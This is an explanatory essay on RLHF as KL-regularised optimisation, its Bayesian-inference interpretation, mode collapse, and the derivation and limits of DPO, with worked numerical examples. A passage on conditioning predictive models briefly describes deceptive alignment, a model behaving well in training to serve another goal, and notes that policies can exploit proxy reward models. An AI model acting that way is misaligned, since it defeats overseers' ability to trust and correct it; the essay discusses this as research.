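# RLHF as Bayesian inference, and DPO as preference training without reinforcement learning

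## How does RLHF work, and what distribution does its KL penalty aim at?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its replies are better. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, which it handles in short pieces called tokens. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents, mostly from the internet. This makes the model good at continuing documents, but not necessarily at doing what a user asks. RLHF makes it better at following requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3. Human labellers preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model.

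In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward and adjusts so that high-reward behaviour becomes more probable. RLHF also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. The objective, reward minus this penalty, has an exact one-line solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted that solution as a Bayesian posterior, a prior distribution updated on evidence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to train on human preferences without reinforcement learning.

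### From comparisons to a reward

The RLHF recipe goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to GPT-2. Ouyang and colleagues used a version with three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy training.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write good replies to a set of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. The trained model is the reference model, π_ref. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π_ref(y|x) to every possible reply y.

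Reward modelling starts with a labeller comparing several of the model's replies to the same prompt. Each comparison label records the prompt x, the preferred reply y_w and the rejected reply y_l, but no score or indication of how much better the preferred reply was. Ziegler and colleagues had tried asking for absolute scores in early experiments, and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine replies at a time. Since a ranking of K replies contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The labels are noisy, as the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

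To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which every reply has a reward r(x, y) and

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of either choice, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. One way to motivate the formula, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) set out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, is to suppose that a person perceives each reply's reward plus some random noise and picks whichever total is higher. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly.

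The reward model is a separate network, usually a copy of the language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

loss(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

with the average taken over the comparisons. A reward model that puts the preferred reply one unit ahead incurs a loss of 0.31 on that pair. If it puts the preferred reply one unit behind, the loss is 1.31. Only differences enter the formula, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift the scores until the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

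Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of a held-out group about 70% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another, but r is still an estimate of what a particular group of people prefer. Everything below takes r as given.

### Training the policy

The model being trained is called the policy, written π. It starts as a copy of π_ref, and the reward model scores its replies to prompts. Training uses reinforcement learning because a reply is a series of discrete token choices, so the score can't simply be differentiated with respect to the network's weights. The standard algorithm is PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO makes better-than-expected choices more probable, but clips the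 ratio between new and old probabilities so that an update gains nothing by moving the ratio outside a narrow band around 1. Zeng and colleagues list newer alternatives, such as RLOO and GRPO, which do without the extra value network that PPO needs. All of these methods approximately optimize the same objective.

Policy training of this kind is online, meaning that it uses replies freshly sampled from the model as it learns, whereas offline training uses a fixed set of replies. The comparisons used to train the reward model can also be collected either way. In the offline runs of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged only replies from the original model. In the online runs, they kept judging replies from the current policy, and the team periodically retrained the reward model on the growing set of comparisons. The team did this because a policy far from its starting point writes replies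 unlike those the reward model was trained on, which makes the scores less trustworthy. Online collection made the system much more complicated, and a bug in data collection, reward modelling or policy training could break the whole run. Ouyang and colleagues used an approach between the two, with most comparisons coming from supervised models and some from PPO policies.

PPO does not work on the raw score. It receives the penalised reward

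r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where β sets the weight of the penalty. A reply that the policy now produces far more often than the reference model did loses part of its reward. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for this. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, and it encourages varied output. In their style tasks it also did part of the job itself: labellers judged only whether a continuation was, say, happy or vividly descriptive, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

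Averaged over the policy's own replies, the log-ratio in the penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)].

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the average runs over samples from p. Suppose a policy π is meant to match some target distribution. Reverse KL, KL(π‖target), averages over the policy's samples. It punishes the policy for producing replies that are improbable under the target, but tolerates it missing some of the target's likely replies. Forward KL, KL(target‖π), averages over the target's samples and punishes exactly those omissions. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, with the demonstrators' replies as the target. (Usage varies: Zeng and colleagues attach the word "forward" to KL(π‖π⁰), where π⁰ is a default policy, when they first define the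 divergence.)

The full objective for policy training is then

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

averaged over prompts.

### The distribution that maximises the objective

Each prompt can be treated on its own, so x can drop out of the notation. Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation in full, and it needs nothing beyond the definition of KL. Writing the penalty as an average puts everything inside one expectation:

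J(π) = E_π[r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β E_π[log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Now r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so it can move into the denominator of the fraction:

J(π) = −β E_π[log(π(y) / {π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)})].

This looks almost like a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the numbers π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not generally sum to 1, so they are not a probability distribution. Dividing by their sum fixes this:

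Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The denominator inside the logarithm equals Z π*(y), and therefore

J(π) = −β E_π[log(π(y) / π*(y)) − log Z] = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Since Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π, the first term is a constant. The second is never positive, and by Gibbs' inequality it is zero only when π = π*. So the best achievable value of J is β log Z, and π* alone achieves it. Maximising the penalised reward means minimising the reverse KL from the policy to π*, the target distribution. (Korbak and colleagues state this relation with a proportionality sign, which hides the additive constant β log Z.)

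The KL penalty in J measures how far the policy is from the reference model, where training starts, whereas KL(π‖π*) measures how far it is from π*, the target of training. The derivation also assumes that π can be any distribution, but a real network has finitely many weights and may only be able to get close to π*.

The formula predates both of the papers that made it prominent. Ziegler and colleagues gave it in 2019 as the optimal policy for their penalised reward. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques and colleagues trained sequence models to maximise E[r]/c − KL(q‖p), where q is the new model and p the original. With c = β, this is J divided by β. They took the approach from KL control, a branch of optimal control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a prior policy, and credited Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik. A related line of work, control as inference, treats choosing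 actions as a probability problem. Its standard reference is Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) traces the use of exponentiated rewards in control as inference to Todorov's work on optimal control. Both Korbak and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues cite Jaques and Levine. Korbak notes in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) that replacing the pretrained model with a uniform distribution reduces the KL penalty to a bonus for randomness, which gives the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

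### A worked example with three replies

Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model gives them rewards 0, 1 and 2. The least probable reply, C, has the highest reward.

At β = 1, each probability is multiplied by e raised to the reward. The products are 0.5 for A, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 for B and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478 for C. They sum to Z = 2.793, and dividing by Z gives π*. Smaller values of β magnify the differences in reward:

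| Reply | π_ref | Reward | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.5 | π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.163 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.801 | 1.000 |

As β approaches 0, the probability of C approaches 1. At β = 10, the probabilities are 0.465, 0.308 and 0.227, which are not far from the reference model's. β controls how much a given reward gap changes the odds. Under the reference model, the odds of C against A are 0.4 to 1. A reward gap of 2 multiplies them by e² ≈ 7.4 at β = 1, and by e⁴ ≈ 55 at β = 0.5.

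In this example, at β = 1, the expected reward under π* is 0.292 × 1 + 0.529 × 2 = 1.350, and KL(π*‖π_ref) is 0.323. The difference is 1.027, which matches the derived value, log 2.793.

Other policies fall short of the optimum of 1.027 by exactly their KL divergence to π*. A policy that stays at π_ref has no penalty and scores its expected reward, 0.700. A policy that always answers C gets the full reward of 2, but its penalty is log(1/0.2) = 1.609, so it scores 0.391, which is worse than not training. At β = 0.5 the penalty halves, and always answering C scores 1.195, which is above the 0.700 for π_ref but below the new optimum of 1.306.

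The always-C policy also shows why the direction of the divergence matters. Its reverse KL to the β = 1 target is only 0.637, because C is likely under the target. Its forward KL is infinite, because the target gives A and B some probability and the policy gives them none.

With three replies, one could compute π* and sample from it directly, without training. This is infeasible for real text because Z sums over every possible reply. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10^112 possible continuations of even 24 tokens, the length Ziegler and colleagues used in training. For a smaller, 124-million-parameter model, they instead estimated the reward that π* would earn by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). The reward in this test was known: a classifier's rating of how positive the text was. They then compared the estimate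 with the reward PPO had achieved. After two million training continuations, the length of their main runs, the policy still earned significantly less than π* would have at the same KL from the reference model. Longer training largely closed the gap. They had no estimate for larger divergences because the reweighting would have needed too many samples.

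## Is RLHF Bayesian inference rather than reward maximisation?

Without the KL penalty, the best policy in the three-reply example answers C every time. Maximising expected reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring reply, or on a few replies if they tie for first place. Korbak and colleagues called this loss of diversity "distribution collapse" and based their case for viewing RLHF as Bayesian inference on it.

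Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward model would prevent it. A policy that has tried every possible reply, and been rewarded accurately for each, still maximises its reward by repeating the best one. Korbak and colleagues argued that we would not want a language model that writes only C, even if C is truly the reply people like most. They cited work on translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code in which reward maximisation made text less fluent or less varied. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman give a simple example in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021). They rewarded a model with 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Endless different sentences would have earned the full reward, but nothing in the objective favoured variety, and the model ended up producing text with very little variety that mentioned Paris as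 often as possible.

Korbak and colleagues argued that a full distribution is useful even in translation or summarisation, where one might want only the single best output. It measures the model's uncertainty, and the single most probable output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples.

### The penalised objective as inference

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and normalises the result. The formula for π* has the same structure. Korbak and colleagues interpret π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, in place of the likelihood, and π* as the posterior.

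For exp(r/β) to be a probability, no reward can be above zero. If rewards have a maximum, we can subtract it from all of them without changing π*. We can then define a yes-or-no event O, "this reply is optimal", with P(O|y) = exp(r(y)/β). In the three-reply example at β = 1, the shifted rewards are −2, −1 and 0, so the likelihoods are 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C. Their average, weighted by the prior, is P(O) = 0.378. The posterior probability of C is 0.2/0.378 = 0.529, as before.

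When a posterior is too expensive to compute, variational inference picks a family of manageable distributions and adjusts one of them until it is close to the posterior. Here the family is the set of distributions that the network can represent. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so for any policy π

log P(O) = log Σ_y π(y) [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]

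≥ E_π[log(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y))]

= E_π[r(y)]/β − KL(π‖π_ref) = J(π)/β.

The last line is called the evidence lower bound because it cannot exceed the log-probability of the evidence. The gap between the two is KL(π‖π*). In the example, log P(O) is −0.973 and the untrained policy scores −1.3, which leaves a gap of 0.327 for training to close. PPO with a KL penalty is therefore a form of variational inference.

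### Choosing a target and sampling from it

Korbak and colleagues thought the main advantage of this view was that it separates deciding which distribution the model should have (modelling) from finding a way to sample from it (inference).

The paper's example is a dialogue system that must never curse but can otherwise behave normally. The target distribution is π*(y) = π_ref(y) b(y)/Z, where b(y) is 1 if the reply contains no curse and 0 if it contains one. (The paper swaps these two values, which would give a system that always curses.) Replies without curses keep their relative probabilities, so the text should stay as fluent and varied as before.

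One can train a policy towards this target, or leave the model alone and filter its replies, drawing from π_ref until a reply contains no curse. Filtering also works for graded rewards if one shifts them as above and keeps each reply with probability exp(r/β). In the three-reply example at β = 1, this keeps every C, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As, and the kept replies follow π* exactly. Filtering needs no training, but it takes a lot of computation when good replies are rare. If one draft in a million is kept, each reply takes a million drafts on average. Training does most of the computation in advance, but only approximates the target.

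The separation also distinguishes two possible causes of a bad result. The target may have been wrong because the reward or β was badly chosen, or training may have failed to reach a good target. Much of the recent dispute about collapse is over which of these happened.

### What the double dissociation establishes

Korbak and colleagues went further and questioned whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. Their evidence was Generative Distributional Control (GDC), which Khalifa and colleagues introduced. GDC minimises the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), whereas RLHF minimises the reverse. Minimising the forward KL requires samples from the target π*, which can't be sampled directly, so GDC samples from a policy and weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the policy. GDC's objective is not the expectation of any reward under the policy,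 but Korbak and colleagues reported that it does about as well as RL with a KL penalty.

They argued that KL minimisation must be what makes RLHF succeed, because it works without RL, whereas RL degenerates without it. They called this argument a double dissociation. One can still describe RLHF as maximising the penalised reward, but that reward depends on the policy being trained, and there is no reason within the RL view to choose it.

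I think "without RL" is too strong for GDC, if RL means a way of training. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) explains that GDC's update samples replies and raises or lowers their log-probabilities according to a weight, which is also how policy-gradient RL works. The algorithm is even called Distributional Policy Gradient. GDC doesn't maximise reward, but it still learns by trial and error. Its target, too, contains the original model, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit comes from Bayesian inference or simply from staying near that model.

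In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood comes from a theory of how the data arose. In RLHF, nobody observes O. Developers stipulate that its probability is exp(r/β) and choose a β that works in practice. Dividing the reward by β has the same effect as making 1/β independent observations of an event with probability exp(r), so β = 0.02 corresponds to 50 observations. Any policy π that gives positive probability to the same replies as π_ref is the posterior for some reward, namely β log(π/π_ref), so calling the target a posterior rules out almost nothing by itself. The equivalence is exact, but its significance for a particular model depends on what the reward measures.

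Korbak and colleagues conceded several limits. They took the reward model as given, although it is a proxy that a policy can exploit and its annotators may not represent the general population. They gave little advice on choosing β or other settings. They also could not explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues (2022), expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The formula for π* does give this relationship in the special case where rewards under π_ref are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is s, the gain in expected reward is s²/β and the divergence is s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√(2KL). But this relationship holds across optimal policies at different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues followed policies during training.

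### Is a posterior the right thing to want?

The argument from collapse depends on a deterministic policy being bad, which is doubtful for many tasks. If someone asks for the shortest path through a maze, the model should give the shortest path every time. If someone wants ten different ideas, the reward can score the ten as a set or penalise ideas that resemble earlier ones. On this view, diversity should be part of the reward, and keeping the model close to internet text is a rough substitute for rewarding diversity directly.

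I think the best reply is that real reward models are unreliable far from the text they were trained on, which was one of the original reasons for the penalty. Internet text also contains a lot of human knowledge and values, which a good Bayesian would not discard because of one piece of evidence. These are good reasons to have some penalty while rewards are imperfect, but they do not show that π* is the ideal target, and they get weaker as reward models improve.

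PPO can also work without an explicit penalty, because its clipping already limits how fast the policy changes. But a long series of small steps can still take the policy arbitrarily far, so training need not end at π*, even though clipping and early stopping can be described as implicit KL penalties. In *Interactions with other approaches* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues accept that the formal result does not cover implicit penalties. They doubt that this gap matters much in practice, citing a finding by Gao and colleagues that an explicit penalty raised the score on the learned reward at a given KL divergence, but not the true reward.

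The Bayesian description is less natural when a model acts in an environment, for example by querying a search engine, because the model controls only its own moves and the environment supplies the rest of the transcript. Conditioning the whole transcript on success would also make lucky search results more probable, which training the model cannot do. In Levine's treatment, the equivalence with inference is exact if the environment is deterministic and variational if it is random. One can still treat the policy as a separate distribution over actions for each situation, but in that case collapse onto the best action is arguably desirable.

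Acting also raises the problem of exploration. An agent unsure about its options should sometimes try one to learn how good it is, so that it can choose better later. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that the popular "RL as inference" approximation can do poorly on very basic problems because it neglects exploration. A small change to the approximation yields K-learning, an algorithm with guarantees of good performance. The criticism matters less for training a policy with a fixed reward model, which can score any reply on request, than for deciding which replies to show human labellers next.

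Others want the Bayesian reading to be true for safety reasons. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose getting useful work from language models by treating them as predictors and conditioning them on suitable observations. A prompt is one way to condition a model, and RL with a KL penalty might be another. They prefer predictors because prediction is a simpler goal than satisfying human preferences, and they argue that training for a complicated goal makes deceptive alignment more likely. A deceptively aligned model pursues some other goal and behaves well in training because that serves it. If RLHF only conditions the pretrained model, the result may still be a predictor.

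They are unsure whether it does. Even if it does, training for helpfulness could condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both fit the reward. To make the likelihood less arbitrary, they suggest asking people how probable it is that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. At β = 1, exp(r) is then a probability that people estimated. I also think the equivalence can't be used to distinguish a predictor from a deceptive agent, because both could have the same π*, which specifies how probable each reply is but not the computation that produces it.

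### Collapse with the penalty in place

Korbak and colleagues credited the KL penalty with preserving the original model's diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the optimal policy gives every action a probability above zero if the reference model does. This is only weak support for their claim, because a probability above zero can still be tiny. In the three-reply example at β = 0.5, the target gives C 80% of the probability and A less than 4%. Measured by entropy, the reference model is about as varied as an even choice among 2.8 replies, and the target about as varied as one among 1.8. At β = 0.1, B's probability is about 7 in 100,000, so even a policy that matched the target perfectly would look collapsed to users.

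GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two replies by more than 10^43. If the two rewards are equal, the replies keep their original ratio at every β, so weakening the penalty doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward term, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability.

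GX-Chen and colleagues change the target instead. Their method, MARA, adjusts the rewards of all replies above a quality threshold so that the target makes them equally probable. They tried it on Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, with user prompts and a learned reward model. A second reward model, not used in training, gave the chat model's replies an average score of 1.28 after training with the standard RLOO algorithm and 1.45 after training with MARA. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 to 4.14, but with standard errors near 0.24, that difference could easily be noise. On a measure of diversity in meaning, MARA scored slightly below RLOO, and both scored below the untrained model.

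Kruszewski and colleagues think the target is fine and blame reverse KL, which does little to penalise a policy for missing some of the target's likely replies. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks them automatically. The reward was 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. With such rewards, as β approaches 0, π* approaches the base model with all the wrong proofs filtered out, like the no-curses target, rather than collapsing. At exactly β = 0, however, every policy that always succeeds gets the same score, even if it produces only one proof per problem.

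The team trained on about 10,000 problems and tested on 200 others, recording how often one attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 256 did. GRPO with no penalty did much better than the base model on single attempts, but the base model did better when each had 16 attempts. On one problem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical. With a penalty of β = 0.1, GRPO still improved on single attempts and kept roughly the base model's coverage. Their own method, α-DPG, trains the model towards the filtered target, with a setting α that moves between forward KL (α = 0) and reverse KL (α = 1). At α = 0.25 it had the best 256-attempt score of any method. At 0.995 and above it matched the RL methods on single attempts, and its update became almost the same as plain reward maximisation.

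This comes close to testing the double dissociation within a single method, and neither extreme fails. Models trained to maximise reward are more reliable on a single attempt, while those trained with forward KL solve more problems when given many tries. The evidence against reverse KL itself is less clear, because most of the RL baselines had no KL penalty and so weren't minimising reverse KL to a fixed target. GX-Chen and colleagues also dispute the theory, since both divergences reach zero if a network is flexible enough to match the target, and the difference between them matters only when it can't. Kruszewski and colleagues do attribute the problem to networks' limited flexibility, but acknowledge that they haven't separated this from the effects of the training process. They tested one base model on one task.

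A smaller experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues is hard to explain either way. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output 1 or 2 at random, with equal reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the standard runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the base model already produced more often. The target distribution would have kept the base model's ratio, and a network that size can surely represent a choice between two digits. Neither the reward nor the prior explains why a few runs apparently settled on 2.

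Random drift could reduce variety even among equally correct answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, describe RL with right-or-wrong rewards as matching the policy's own distribution restricted to correct answers, a target that moves with the policy. An ideal update leaves the proportions among correct answers unchanged, but real updates use finite samples. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers, 1 and 2, equal probability, and a batch happens to contain six 1s and four 2s. The update shifts the policy towards 1, and the next batch is drawn from the shifted policy. These errors average out to zero, but the expected entropy still falls because drift in either direction reduces variety. Huang and colleagues prove this for a simplified process in which a model repeatedly trains on its own samples, under a condition on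 the shape of the entropy function. The proof still applies if every sample gets a reward of −1, and entropy also fell in their experiment with that reward, although one would expect it to spread the probability out.

The proposed remedy, Conditional KL, penalises only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, so the policy can move probability from wrong answers to right ones without penalty. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, Conditional KL reached higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much diversity among correct answers. Models trained with no penalty did better on problems like those in training, but their performance collapsed on the much harder Apex 2025 set.

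## How does DPO remove the reinforcement learning, and what does its proof establish?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy without drawing fresh replies from it or scoring them, as PPO and its relatives do. The formula for π* gives the best policy for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues inverted it to find the reward for which a given policy would be best.

### From the formula to a loss

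Taking logarithms of π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

This doesn't look like progress, because Z(x) still sums over every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both. It cancels:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log[π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

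The right-hand side now contains only probabilities that language models can compute. The last step is to put the trainable policy π in place of the unknown π* and make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

loss(π) = −E[log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])].

This is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward r̂ = β log(π/π_ref) in place of r. The replies are already in the dataset, so one can differentiate the loss directly, without reinforcement learning. Each step needs the log-probabilities of two recorded replies under two models, with no sampling, reward network or value network.

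In the three-reply example at β = 1, the implicit rewards under π* are log(0.179/0.5) = −1.027 for A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C. Each is lower than the true reward by the same amount, log Z = 1.027, so the gaps between A and B and between B and C stay at 1.

The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

∇loss = −β E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))].

The second bracket raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The first factor is a weight, which is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. It starts at 0.5 for every pair because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred reply's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected reply's, and would be 0.88 if it were 2 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model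 degenerate.

The weight also limits how far training moves the policy, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. People in the example prefer C to A 88% of the time. When C's implicit reward is 2 above A's, 88 comparisons in 100 push C up with weight 0.12 and the other 12 push it down with weight 0.88, so the effects cancel and the gap stays at 2. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule that a step raises a reply's probability if the reply wins more often than the current policy implies.

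This balance requires disagreement in the labels. If each pair appears only once in the dataset, no label favours the rejected response, so a flexible enough policy can always reduce the loss by widening the gap, whatever β is. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Fisch and others in which implicit rewards grew towards infinity in this way.

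### What the theorem covers

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They prove in two lemmas that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Comparisons therefore can't identify the true reward exactly, but the missing information doesn't affect the optimal policy.

By Theorem 1, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that β is positive and π_ref gives every reply some probability. The proof obtains this form by subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class. A further proposition shows that each class has only one such reward.

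Writing the reward in terms of a policy still allows every pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows. Suppose the comparisons follow that model, cover every reply and are unlimited in number, and the policy can represent any distribution. Then the policy that minimises the DPO loss is π* for the true reward. RLHF would reach the same policy with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also finds that both methods can recover the optimum when the networks can represent the true reward and the optimal policy.

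The algebra doesn't require π* to give the preferred reply more probability than the rejected one, although Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence fails otherwise. At β = 10 in the three-reply example, π* gives A a probability of 0.465 and C only 0.227, although C has the higher reward. The implicit rewards still differ by 2, and DPO and RLHF still have the same optimum. Yang and colleagues do show that a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the model favours the preferred reply, since the loss measures improvement over the reference model.

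In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for a broad family of DPO-like losses. If the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, training with these losses can't improve it on the second group without making it worse on the first. RLHF has the same problem, because π* also moves away from the reference model wherever rewards differ.

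### "Secretly a reward model"

The paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Any policy is indeed optimal for its own implicit reward, but that reward may be bad.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit and explicit reward models built from the same language models and trained on the same data with the same loss. In one test, the models learned to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the explicit models still got every pair right, while the implicit ones got about 2% right, far worse than guessing. An explicit model scores its internal representation of the reply, which reflects meaning. An implicit reward is a sum over the reply's particular tokens, so raising it for one wording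 can lower it for another wording with the same meaning.

In more realistic tests on six models, implicit rewards also handled paraphrased and translated replies worse than explicit rewards did, but they matched or beat explicit rewards when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalise across diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model averaged 55.4, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model of the same size, averaged 70.0. The two models did not share training data, however.

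Implicit models can learn to recognise good replies without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing good replies does not explain why these models do worse. Razin and Lin's team showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a graph once. Their implicit models told valid cycles from invalid ones with 99% accuracy on new graphs, but could not produce a single valid cycle. Although the accuracy is reassuring about the reward, the failure to produce cycles is worrying for DPO's users, who want the policy.

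### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled experiment, GPT-2-large was trained to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the team could plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 runs covering several methods and settings, DPO earned the most reward at every divergence, beating even a PPO policy trained on the classifier's own scores. Since π* is the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence, this result suggests that PPO fell short because of its optimisation rather than its objective. Ziegler and colleagues had also found that PPO did not reach π* in their standard training time.

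The second task was summarising Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the summaries against ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. PPO was much more sensitive to temperature. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, though two raters agreed with each other only 65% of the time. On news articles, the same policies won against human-written summaries 36% of the time for DPO and 26% for PPO.

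The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline because the team found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the base model. As a stand-in, they used best-of-128 sampling, which draws 128 replies and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well with a single reply, and was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the preferred replies in the dataset.

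These results show that DPO worked and that this team found it easier to get working than PPO. They are weaker evidence that DPO beats PPO done well. Later comparisons with online training examine that question. DPO spread quickly anyway, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts its many variants by their data, training procedure, constraints and effects on the model.

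### Why preferred replies can become less likely

The theorem assumes comparisons that cover every reply. Real datasets often contain two replies per prompt, and the loss fixes only the gap between them. Suppose that in the three-reply example people compare only B and C, as many times as we like. Two very different policies then reach the minimum of the loss:

| Reply | Reward | π_ref | π* at β = 1 | Another policy with the same loss |
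|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.845 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.292 | 0.055 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.100 |

Both policies put C's implicit reward exactly 1 above B's. But the policy in the last column has halved the probability of C, the best reply, and moved most of its probability to A, the worst reply, which appeared in no comparison. The policy's expected reward fell from 0.700 before training to 0.255. An explicit reward model would also have to guess A's reward from these comparisons. But PPO would sample A during training, and the KL penalty would then discourage the policy from overproducing it.

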